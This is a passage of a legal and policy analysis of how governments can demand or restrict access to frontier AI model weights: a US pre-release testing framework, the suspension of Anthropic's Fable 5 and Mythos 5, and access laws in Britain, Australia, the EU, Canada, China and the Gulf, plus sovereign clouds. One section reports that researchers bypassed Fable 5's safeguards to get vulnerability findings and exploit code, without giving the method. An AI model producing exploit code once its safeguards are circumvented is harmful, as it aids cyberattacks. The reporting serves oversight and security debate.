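The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could offer the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process for testing their cyberattack and defence capabilities. Developers' intellectual property must have appropriate protection during the tests. The order does not define "access", so it leaves open whether the government would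 use a model on the developer's machines or receive a copy of the weights. It also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October Conner listed several unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release.

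### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered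 the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong, though all of this is the company's own account.

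Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to future models with important national-security capabilities, and to provide staff to help test them.

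The episode seems to have affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its choice may not have been entirely free.

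### Control over availability

The June order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to give the government the weights. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that when people use a model over the internet, its weights never leave the developer's servers. Anthropic could therefore restore the service in full once the government lifted the order. If investigators had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have undone the copying.

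A secret warrant for a model's weights might not interrupt any customer's work, whereas the June order cut off hundreds of millions of people at once. Keeping data in Europe would not have helped, since a Paris bank sending its prompts to a Frankfurt data centre would still have lost both models. A customer with its own copy of the weights could physically have kept running them, but most leading American developers do not supply copies of their best models.

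The order was easiest to justify legally where it covered model weights. Export controls cover "technology", and giving a foreign national a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology to that person's country. Answering a foreign user's prompt is much less clearly a release. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published by the Harvard Law Review, notes that users never see the weights, the source code or the model's design, and that the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

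The government could argue that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay replies that under export rules, giving a program's machine-readable code to a foreign national in the United States is not an export, even though experts can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good reply, but Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that individual answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That theory might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would not easily justify banning every foreign user.

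The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rule-making. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but its requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

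The same power could affect hosts that store weights abroad. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Under such controls, a host might need a licence to move weights from Frankfurt to Dublin, or even between companies within Germany.

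### The "kill switch" dispute

European politicians quickly called the withdrawal proof that Washington could turn off technology Europe depended on. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a real "kill-switch" and was willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said Europe could not keep relying on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Technology executives in Asia used the disruption to promote their own models.

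Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded in a cable to diplomats dated 16 July, four months before his cable about the CLOUD Act. According to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, the cable says there is no government "magic button" and rejects the idea that "pausing narrow uses or requiring a 30-day testing window" amounts to a kill switch. Those descriptions don't fit well, because the June order covered every use of both models by foreign nationals and the executive order calls the 30-day testing voluntary.

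Christakis makes a better argument for the American side in *The Anthropic episode*. He thinks the order may have been a response to a real security concern, or a disproportionate response, but was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The facts mostly support him, because the order applied to foreign nationals from every country and the shutdown also affected American users. European customers still had good reason to worry, because they lost both models for more than two weeks over a dispute in which their governments had no say, and the officials who imposed the controls did not need a judge's approval.

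## What can other governments demand from hosts and data centres within their reach?

A developer that leaves its American host to escape US orders must still store its weights in some country, which will have its own access powers. Britain secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read customers' data. Canada has brought criminal charges against a French host over records from servers outside Canada. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. Some of the largest data centres planned for American models are in the Gulf, where the local partners have close ties to the ruling families.

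### Orders to a company and power over a building

A court that orders a company to produce data needs power only over the company. Officers with a search warrant for a building go in and take what they need, which they can lawfully do only in their own country. *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025), a Canadian lawyer's commentary on the OVHcloud case, points out that French police would probably arrest Canadian officers who turned up in Paris with an Ontario warrant.

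The country where a data centre is located can send the host an order. It can also send police or soldiers to seize the drives and give the staff orders, and a head office abroad cannot stop them. Encryption may make a seized drive useless, and some hardware is designed to keep model weights unreadable even to someone with physical access to the machine. But an engineer with working access may be able to copy the weights, and the government can threaten to jail an engineer who refuses. A developer therefore needs to know where its host's staff live as well as where the servers are.

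The main access laws outside the United States differ most in whether anybody independent of the investigators has to approve a demand.

| Power | What it compels | Who approves it | Secrecy | Data held abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK technical capability notice | Keeping the ability to carry out warrants | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Required unless the minister permits disclosure | Covered |
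| Australian assistance and capability notices | Help with existing tools, or building new ones | Agency heads or ministers | Required, with exceptions | Covered if the company has users in Australia |
| EU e-Evidence order | Data that a provider stores | A judge, for content | The provider must keep the order confidential | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Access to a general-purpose model for testing | The European Commission | Officials must protect trade secrets | Covered if the developer offers the model in the EU |
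| Canadian production order | Documents and data | A judge or justice of the peace | Only if a judge orders it | Covered, according to several courts |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Help with intelligence work | The intelligence agencies themselves | Required | Not addressed |
| China's Data Security Law | Cooperation when police or security agencies collect data | The agencies, under internal procedures | Not addressed | Mainly concerns data handled in China |

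### Britain's order to Apple

Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a UK minister give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the operator to maintain the ability to carry out later warrants, so that it cannot respond to one by saying its systems make compliance impossible. The notice does not itself require the operator to hand over data. The Act defines telecommunications operators broadly enough to include most cloud hosts and probably chatbot companies.

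Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the likely cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision. The notice can require the company to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator", which does not seem to cover files that a customer encrypts before uploading them. Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the company must comply and needs the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements.

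The best-known notice concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that stores encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read most of what they keep in iCloud, even with a warrant. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had demanded access to such data anywhere in the world. Later that month Apple announced that it was withdrawing the feature from British users, and it went to court. Privacy International, a campaign group, has its own case against the government. According to the timeline in its *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the government had withdrawn the first notice and issued another covering only "British users". Apple's first case ended that month because of a "change in circumstances", and newspapers reported a new one in August 2026.

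The government refused for almost two years to confirm or deny any of this. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers, recorded that five members of the US Congress had written to it opposing secret proceedings. On 19 November 2026, in its judgment in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), it stated openly that the government had given Apple a notice. The anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the judges inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind newspaper reports citing government sources. Official confirmation would therefore tell hostile actors little they did not already know. The notice's contents remain secret.

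The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers. A government spokesperson said that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). But Apple does not have that ability for users of Advanced Data Protection, so it would have to redesign or withdraw the feature. Martin writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing it.

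A similar notice could require a host to stay able to read the prompts and outputs of a managed model service. Model weights are a less obvious target, but British agencies can get "equipment interference" warrants, which let them break into or otherwise access computers to obtain any kind of information. A notice can require a company to stay able to help with those warrants. The government can enforce a notice in court against a company outside the UK only if the notice relates to interception or to communications data, such as who contacted whom and when. A foreign host with no British company could probably ignore a notice about equipment interference, but most large hosts have a British company.

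Such a notice would also affect orders from other countries, because a host that keeps encryption keys to satisfy the British government can no longer tell a US court that it is unable to decrypt the data.

### Australia's assistance law

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, agencies can ask a company for voluntary help or issue a technical assistance notice, which compels it to help using tools it already has. The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval, can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires the company to build a new capability. The law covers foreign companies with users in Australia. Disclosing a notice without authority can lead to five years in prison.

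No judge has to approve these notices, although agencies still need a warrant for the data itself if they would have needed one before. But the Australian law, unlike the British provisions on capability notices, forbids notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products. That ban would probably rule out an order to give the police a master key to every customer's stored weights, but probably not an order to copy one named developer's weights using access the host already has.

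### European orders and the AI Act

Some of the European governments that object to the CLOUD Act have similar powers. Propp (2026) writes in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. The Canadian law firm Osler makes a similar point about Canada and Britain in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*. Britain has a separate statute for overseas production orders, which its police use to obtain stored data.

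The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, whose rules apply from 18 August 2026, lets the authorities of one member state send an order directly to a provider in another. Osler notes that it does not matter where the data is stored. Foreign companies that offer services in the EU must have an establishment or representative there to receive orders. Providers normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

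The Regulation fits model weights better than the Stored Communications Act (SCA) does, because its definition of content covers almost any digital data that is not a subscriber or traffic record. It also has a safeguard that the CLOUD Act lacks. When police in one country demand content, they must in many cases notify the authorities in the country where the provider has its establishment or representative, and those authorities can refuse the demand on certain grounds. Notification is not required, for example, when both the crime and the suspect are local to the country making the demand. Under both the Regulation and the US Justice Department's guidance, investigators should normally approach the business that controls the data before they approach its host.

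Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its developer complies with the Act or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can request access through the interface that software uses to send the model prompts, or through other technical means, "including source code". If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

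Article 92 applies to the developer, so the Commission could not use it to make a host hand over a customer's model. It also does not expressly mention weights or require the developer to give the Commission a copy. Some tests need direct access to the weights, such as those that examine what happens inside the model as it answers, but the developer could let officials run them on its machines. That would probably satisfy the Commission's stated purpose without creating another copy that someone could steal.

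### The Canadian case against OVHcloud

On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered OVHcloud's French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary to produce information about the customers linked to four internet addresses. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police wanted it for a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police asked for subscriber details and metadata, but not the contents of communications.

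The subsidiary argued that it did not have the data. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that, according to court documents, the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's records. The parent said that it had no physical presence in Canada and that French law prohibited it from complying. France's 1968 blocking statute forbids companies from giving certain sensitive information to foreign authorities except through official channels. OVHcloud's lawyer in Paris warned of up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 per violation.

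The French government supported OVHcloud. The economy ministry office that oversees the blocking statute wrote in May 2024 and January 2025 that handing the data directly to the Canadian police would be illegal. In February 2025 the justice ministry promised to speed up a request under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. OVHcloud had already preserved the data, so the police could expect to get it through the treaty.

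On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. She found that:

- the subsidiary had "possession or control", partly because it had helped the police in earlier cases and was able to have the data preserved;
- the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, since the group runs data centres there and its website presents it as a single global business;
- the French statute applied but was rarely enforced, so the company faced no "real risk" of prosecution;
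- the police did not have to use the treaty, and national security outweighed France's interests.

The idea of a virtual presence comes from *Brecknell*, a 2018 British Columbia appeal ruling about the advertising site Craigslist. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes an earlier Quebec case in which the police sought Snapchat data stored in California that nobody could access from Canada. The court still held that the law allowed the order.

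privacylawyer.ca makes a good case that the OVHcloud ruling went too far. Craigslist had promised to obey a Canadian order if the police obtained one, whereas OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. The subsidiary's earlier help also shows only that the parent was willing to cooperate. If courts treat voluntary help as evidence of control, the local staff of foreign hosts have a reason to stop helping the police at all.

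The court's treatment of French law seems weaker still. The court could have obtained the same records through a treaty request, without asking anyone to risk prosecution in France. Such requests are often slow, which is usually a strong argument for a direct order, but France had offered to expedite this one, and the company was not a suspect and had secured the evidence.

In late October 2025, the companies asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the ruling and urgently suspend the order, which had a deadline of 27 October. No decision on the review appears to be public, so the September ruling is the latest known. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. OVHcloud intends to contest the charges and says French authorities would process a treaty request within weeks.

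This ruling concerns account records and does not bind courts outside Ontario, but its reasoning about jurisdiction does not depend on the type of data. Canadian production orders also cover documents and data generally, so prosecutors would not have to show that a model's weights are a communication. A Canadian order could therefore cover the weights of a Paris developer that rents machines from a French host to avoid American orders.

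According to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, Canada's Supreme Court has held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in electronic data held by a service provider, including information that US authorities can get without a warrant. The rules may change. Bill C-22, on surveillance capabilities, would also amend the Criminal Code under the heading "Timely Access to Data and Information" (Parliament of Canada, *Lawful Access Act, 2026*, third-reading text, 2026).

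### China's duty to cooperate

China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, obliges all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence officers with the necessary approval can enter restricted places, question people and take files. They can also requisition buildings and communications equipment. The law requires the agencies to respect human rights and lets people report abuses. But it does not require a judge to approve a demand, and it provides no procedure for a company to contest one before complying.

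The law is not confined to communications or customer records, so it makes no difference to a Chinese host whether weights count as content.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but these are internal. The fine for refusing is at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is small for a large host, but the state could also revoke its licences or detain its managers. The same law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official permission. A host is therefore unlikely to risk breaking it to comply with a US warrant for model weights stored in Shanghai.

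Leading American developers do not offer their models in China, so the greater risk for foreign developers is a data centre that a Chinese host runs elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Lawyers disagree about whether China's intelligence law covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But the parent company and its senior managers are in China, and would find it hard to refuse if the intelligence agencies told them to have the subsidiary copy a customer's files.

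### American models in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, as much power as several nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt part of it, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser.

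In the same month, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom.

Some American models' weights are almost certainly in the Gulf already. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it used its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, and a machine needs a model's weights in memory to answer a prompt. The most capable models may not be there, because a developer could run older or smaller models in Abu Dhabi and send prompts for its best one to the United States, with a short delay. A developer could also train a model at a Gulf site, but then the unfinished weights would be there.

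Companies need a US licence to export advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions. In November 2025 it approved exports to G42 and Humain of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Such terms have mainly reflected concern that China might get the chips or use them remotely. They also help protect model weights from thieves, but guards and access logs offer little protection against the host government, which licenses the guards.

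The United States has no standing rule on where developers may put their weights. A regulation issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement on an individual developer, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

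When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security commitments in what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. These commitments bind the companies, but they would probably not stop the UAE from using its ordinary powers to enter a building or direct a local employee.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, in which the host country agrees to give up some of its authority. Estonia was the first country to set one up, under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, and keeps backups of essential state records there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, or search or seize what is inside.

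Gulf states want to offer something similar to businesses. A 2018 Bahraini law applies the law of a foreign customer's home country to data the customer stores in a Bahraini data centre. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow three arrangements. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, a company could run one under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and a foreign government, or a Saudi host could apply a chosen foreign country's law to its customers' data.

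These arrangements replace one government's access powers with another's. If a Saudi data centre applied US law, a US warrant could be easier to enforce there than it is today. An American developer already has to obey US orders, so it would lose little and might gain protection from Saudi ones. A German company using the same data centre would have more reason to object.

The Estonian model also offers stronger protection than a change of applicable law, because Estonia's agreement bars entry to the building as well. If Saudi law no longer applied to a file, the Saudi police would have no legal basis for demanding it, but they could still enter the building where it is held.

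### If the host country changes its mind

A developer's contract with a local operator is the easiest promise to take to court. The contract can provide for arbitration in London or New York. A successful claim would bring only money, which the developer may be able to collect by seizing the operator's assets abroad. But the operator would probably argue that its own government left it no choice, and many contracts excuse a party in that situation.

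A data embassy that rests on domestic law alone lasts only as long as the host government wants it to. The authority that made the law can repeal it, and a monarchy without an elected legislature could do so overnight. A treaty is harder to escape because the state stays bound under international law even if it changes its own statutes, but that obligation can be hard to enforce. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran in May 1980 to release the hostages, and Iran held them for another eight months. Embassies have much older and more widely accepted legal protection than data centres do.

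The US government can enforce export conditions without going through a foreign court. If the UAE took a developer's weights, Washington could stop further chip deliveries, penalise companies that broke their licence terms and forbid Americans to maintain the equipment. These threats are probably the best protection a developer has in the Gulf, because both governments there have committed heavily to becoming AI centres and need American chips to do so. The threats would be weaker once the data centres were full of working chips, or if another supplier could replace Nvidia.

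None of these remedies can make a government give up a copy of the weights. A developer that relies on promises should therefore place in a country only models it could tolerate losing.

### Is the CLOUD Act like China's rules?

In a cable of 23 November 2026, Marco Rubio told American diplomats that the CLOUD Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) adds that the diplomats have until 19 December to raise the subject with foreign governments.

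Rubio is right about the safeguards in criminal investigations. A judge must approve a US warrant, and the provider can contest it, as Microsoft did in the Ireland case. A US subpoena has weaker safeguards, but a company can still challenge it in court. Providers also publish how many demands they receive. The Chinese laws offer no comparable independent check, and China publishes no similar figures.

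China's law is an intelligence law, so the closer American equivalent is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires no court order for each foreign target. Oversight of the programme by a court and Congress is a real difference from China, but it mainly protects Americans. For a foreign company whose model weights an agency wants, the gap between the two systems is narrower than Rubio suggests.

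American orders also reach much further in practice. Propp cites the European Commission's estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. The study of 775 data-centre projects also found a much larger role for American operators than for Chinese ones. The CLOUD Act explicitly covers data stored abroad, while the Chinese laws are unclear on this. A European developer's weights are therefore far more likely to be within reach of a US order than of a Chinese one, though the developer would have less chance to object to a Chinese order.

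## Do European blocking rules and sovereign clouds keep US orders out?

European law can make it illegal for a host to obey a US order, but it cannot stop a US court from punishing a host that refuses. A sovereign cloud, which is a cloud service whose owners, staff, location or technology limit foreign control, can do more than a blocking rule because a company cannot hand over a developer's weights if it does not control them. The protection depends on who owns the operator, who can log in and who writes the software. A sovereign cloud helps much less when the customer uses a closed American model, because the model's developer must obey US orders wherever the host is.

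### What the Data Act requires of hosts

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Much of it concerns data from connected products such as cars and farm machinery, but two articles deal with foreign governments that want data from cloud providers.

Article 28 of the EU Data Act requires a host to publish the jurisdiction that the infrastructure behind each service is subject to, and to describe in general terms how it prevents foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. This may tell a developer less than it needs to know. An American host with servers in Frankfurt could list only Germany, because the article requires it to disclose the jurisdiction over its infrastructure, not every country whose courts can give the company orders.

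Article 32 requires hosts to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent such access. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2024) gives encryption, frequent audits, certification and changes to company policies as examples. The duty covers only data in the EU, so it doesn't protect model weights that a Berlin start-up keeps in Virginia.

A host that receives a foreign order may honour it in two situations:

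- The order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, between the foreign country and the EU or a member state.
- No such agreement exists, but the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to set out its reasons and proportionality, lets a court review the host's objections, and lets that court take account of interests that EU or national law protects.

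The conditions in the second case apply only if compliance would risk breaking EU or national law. The Commission mentions trade secrets and intellectual property as interests that can create such a conflict, so an order for a developer's unpublished weights would probably create one.

A US warrant served directly on the host does not rest on a treaty. It might still meet the other conditions, because it must describe a crime and the data sought, the host can contest it, and US judges can weigh foreign interests under the doctrine of comity. A grand jury subpoena would be less likely to meet them, since it need not give reasons. A section 702 directive would probably not meet them, because the intelligence agencies do not have to link their target to any offence.

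The conditions apply "in the absence of an international agreement", but the United States has legal assistance treaties with both Germany and the EU. A strict regulator could therefore conclude that American investigators must use those treaties and that no direct order is acceptable, however good its safeguards. No court appears to have decided this.

A host that is unsure whether an order meets the conditions can ask the national authority that handles treaty requests, which in Germany is the Federal Office of Justice. If the host thinks the order affects national security or defence, it must ask. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, treats only an opinion on security or defence as binding, according to its *International governmental access to data*. The host may refuse the order if the authority does not reply within a month or finds that the order fails the conditions.

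Under Article 32, a host that complies with an order must supply only the minimum amount of data and tell the customer beforehand. But the host can stay silent for as long as a criminal investigation requires secrecy, so Article 32 would often not help a developer whose host is under a US nondisclosure order.

### Which rules cover weights and prompts

Article 32 protects only non-personal data. Model weights would usually count as non-personal, because someone who reads the numbers in a model file learns nothing about any individual.

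Model weights seem to count as "data" under Article 32 of the Data Act, because the Act defines data as any digital representation of information, and the Commission's explanation of Article 32 includes trade secrets. The US government's lawyers could still argue that a model is a digital asset, like an application, because the Act's rules on changing cloud providers refer to "exportable data and digital assets", while Article 32 mentions only data.

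A better objection is that models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat people's names or addresses. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models store no personal data. A few months later, in December, the EDPB, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that the developer has to show that the chance of extracting such data is insignificant. Under the EDPB's approach, a model fine-tuned on patients' letters is more likely to count as personal data than one that writes computer code.

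Prompts, outputs, usage logs and training data often identify people, in which case the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies instead. Its Article 48 allows EU countries to recognise or enforce a foreign order for personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement. A host may still rely on the regulation's other grounds for sending data abroad, but these are narrow. In 2019 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that, without a treaty, a host could lawfully obey a CLOUD Act warrant only in exceptional cases, such as to protect someone's life.

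A company that breaks the GDPR's transfer rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states set the penalties for breaching Article 32 of the Data Act. A host may therefore face a larger fine for handing over one user's chat history than for handing over a complete model, although losing the model could do far more damage.

### When US law requires what EU law forbids

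In the earlier example, US prosecutors sent an American host a warrant for a Berlin start-up's weights in Frankfurt. Suppose the German authority decides the warrant fails the Data Act's conditions. The host would probably try to avoid choosing between the two laws. It could ask the prosecutors to approach the start-up or use the treaty with Germany. If they refused, it could ask the US court to excuse it from complying on grounds of comity. The court does not have to wait for the German authority's answer.

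If the court insists, the host must break one of the two laws. The US Supreme Court said in *Aérospatiale* (1987), a case involving France's blocking statute, that such laws do not take away an American court's power to order a company within its jurisdiction to produce evidence. A US court can consider the penalties the company faces abroad, but it may give little weight to a penalty that nobody imposes. The Canadian judge in the OVHcloud case reasoned the same way. A US court can fine the host for contempt every day until it complies, so an American host would most likely obey the US order.

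Propp compares the Data Act with the EU's older blocking statute, which the EU activated in 2018 against US sanctions on Iran, and concludes that neither "has proved notably effective in practice". The blocking statute's record supports this conclusion, since large European companies left Iran anyway to keep their access to the American market. There is much less evidence on the Data Act, whose rules had applied for only nine months when he wrote. No authority appears to have publicly punished a host under Article 32.

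A few large fines might make the article more effective, because American judges would then have to take the risk of punishment in Europe seriously. Until then, it probably helps mainly by giving a host an argument that investigators should go through the treaty, which lets a German authority examine the request.

### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

A blocking law leaves the host in control of the data but forbids it to use that control for a foreign government. Sovereign clouds are meant to take control away from companies under that government's jurisdiction, though the extent to which they do so varies widely.

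| | US company's European unit | US technology, European operator | European provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS, Bleu | OVHcloud, Scaleway |
| Ownership | The American parent can give it instructions | European owners | European owners, sometimes with a US subsidiary |
| Staff | Live in Europe but work for the American group | Work for the European operator | Work for the provider; some may be abroad |
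| Software updates | The American group writes and installs them | The American supplier writes them; the operator installs them | Several suppliers, including American chip companies |
| Support | The American group's engineers | The American supplier, for difficult faults | Suppliers of individual components |

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. German companies run it with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says the cloud can keep operating if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. These arrangements make it harder for someone in the United States to read a customer's files without permission. But Amazon owns the German companies, so a US court would almost certainly find that it controls the data they hold. A German manager could refuse to copy a customer's weights because European law forbids it. Amazon could then replace the manager,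 and the court could keep fining Amazon until it produced the weights.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He said that he could not, but that it had never happened. No American-owned provider could give that guarantee. Microsoft's figures for late 2025 include one disclosure of an EU or EFTA organisation's content to US agencies, though the organisation was not necessarily French.

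France has encouraged a different design, in which a European company runs American software in its own data centres. S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, uses Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Both were set up to meet the requirements of SecNumCloud, a qualification from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The qualification lasts three years, and providers must pass an annual audit, according to EconoTimes.

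SecNumCloud combines security requirements with limits on foreign ownership. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24 percent of the capital or votes, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent. The individual limit is just below the 25 percent threshold in US banking law, which Hemmings and colleagues think courts might borrow to decide who controls data. Non-EU suppliers must also be technically unable to access customers' data. Amazon could not meet the ownership rules with its own service, but S3NS, which uses Google's technology, obtained the qualification in December 2025.

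A US warrant ordering Google to produce model weights from S3NS would probably fail, because Google does not control the company or operate its machines. Software updates are the main remaining weakness. S3NS can test an update before installing it, but a well-hidden backdoor is very hard to find among millions of lines of code, and S3NS cannot delay urgent security fixes for long.

Technical support can also expose model weights by accident. When a server crashes, the operator may send the software supplier a copy of the machine's memory to help find the fault. If the server was running a model, the copy could contain part of the weights. The operator should inspect such files before sending them, or let the supplier's engineers examine them only on the operator's premises.

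The US government could also forbid Google or Microsoft from supplying updates. S3NS or Bleu could keep their machines running for a while, but their services would become less secure as unpatched flaws accumulated. SecNumCloud therefore protects better against US demands for data than against US restrictions on technology.

A fully European provider such as OVHcloud or Scaleway depends less on any one American company. But US prosecutors might try to reach OVHcloud's European data through its American subsidiary, especially if engineers there can log in to European systems. AI customers also depend on Nvidia, whose processors handle the weights and whose drivers run on the same machines. An order requiring Nvidia to add a secret copying function would probably be as hard to justify as the FBI's demand that Apple write new software.

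The provider safest from US orders is one with European owners, no American business and no staff access from the United States. Such providers have often lacked the services customers want. Propp recalls that France's data protection authority and courts accepted in 2023 that only Microsoft had the capabilities to run the Health Data Hub, which holds French residents' health data. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider.

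### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set common sovereignty standards for the cloud services that public authorities buy. Propp and Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describe four levels. The shares are the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would fall under each level.

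| Level | Main requirements | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company, possibly a US group's subsidiary, keeps the data and infrastructure in the EU; no foreign law makes the provider report unexploited software flaws | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff in the EU; cybersecurity certification; audits of foreign source code; measures against foreign access and shutdowns | About 20% |
| 3 | European ownership and control, or a provider from an approved country | Under 10% |
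| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or its software; stricter cybersecurity certification | About 1% |

Level 2 would require American-owned hosts to prevent US authorities from obtaining customers' data, even though a US court could order the hosts to produce it. Setting up a separate European subsidiary would not resolve this conflict. The host would need to be technically unable to produce readable data, which would mean encrypting the data with keys that the host does not hold.

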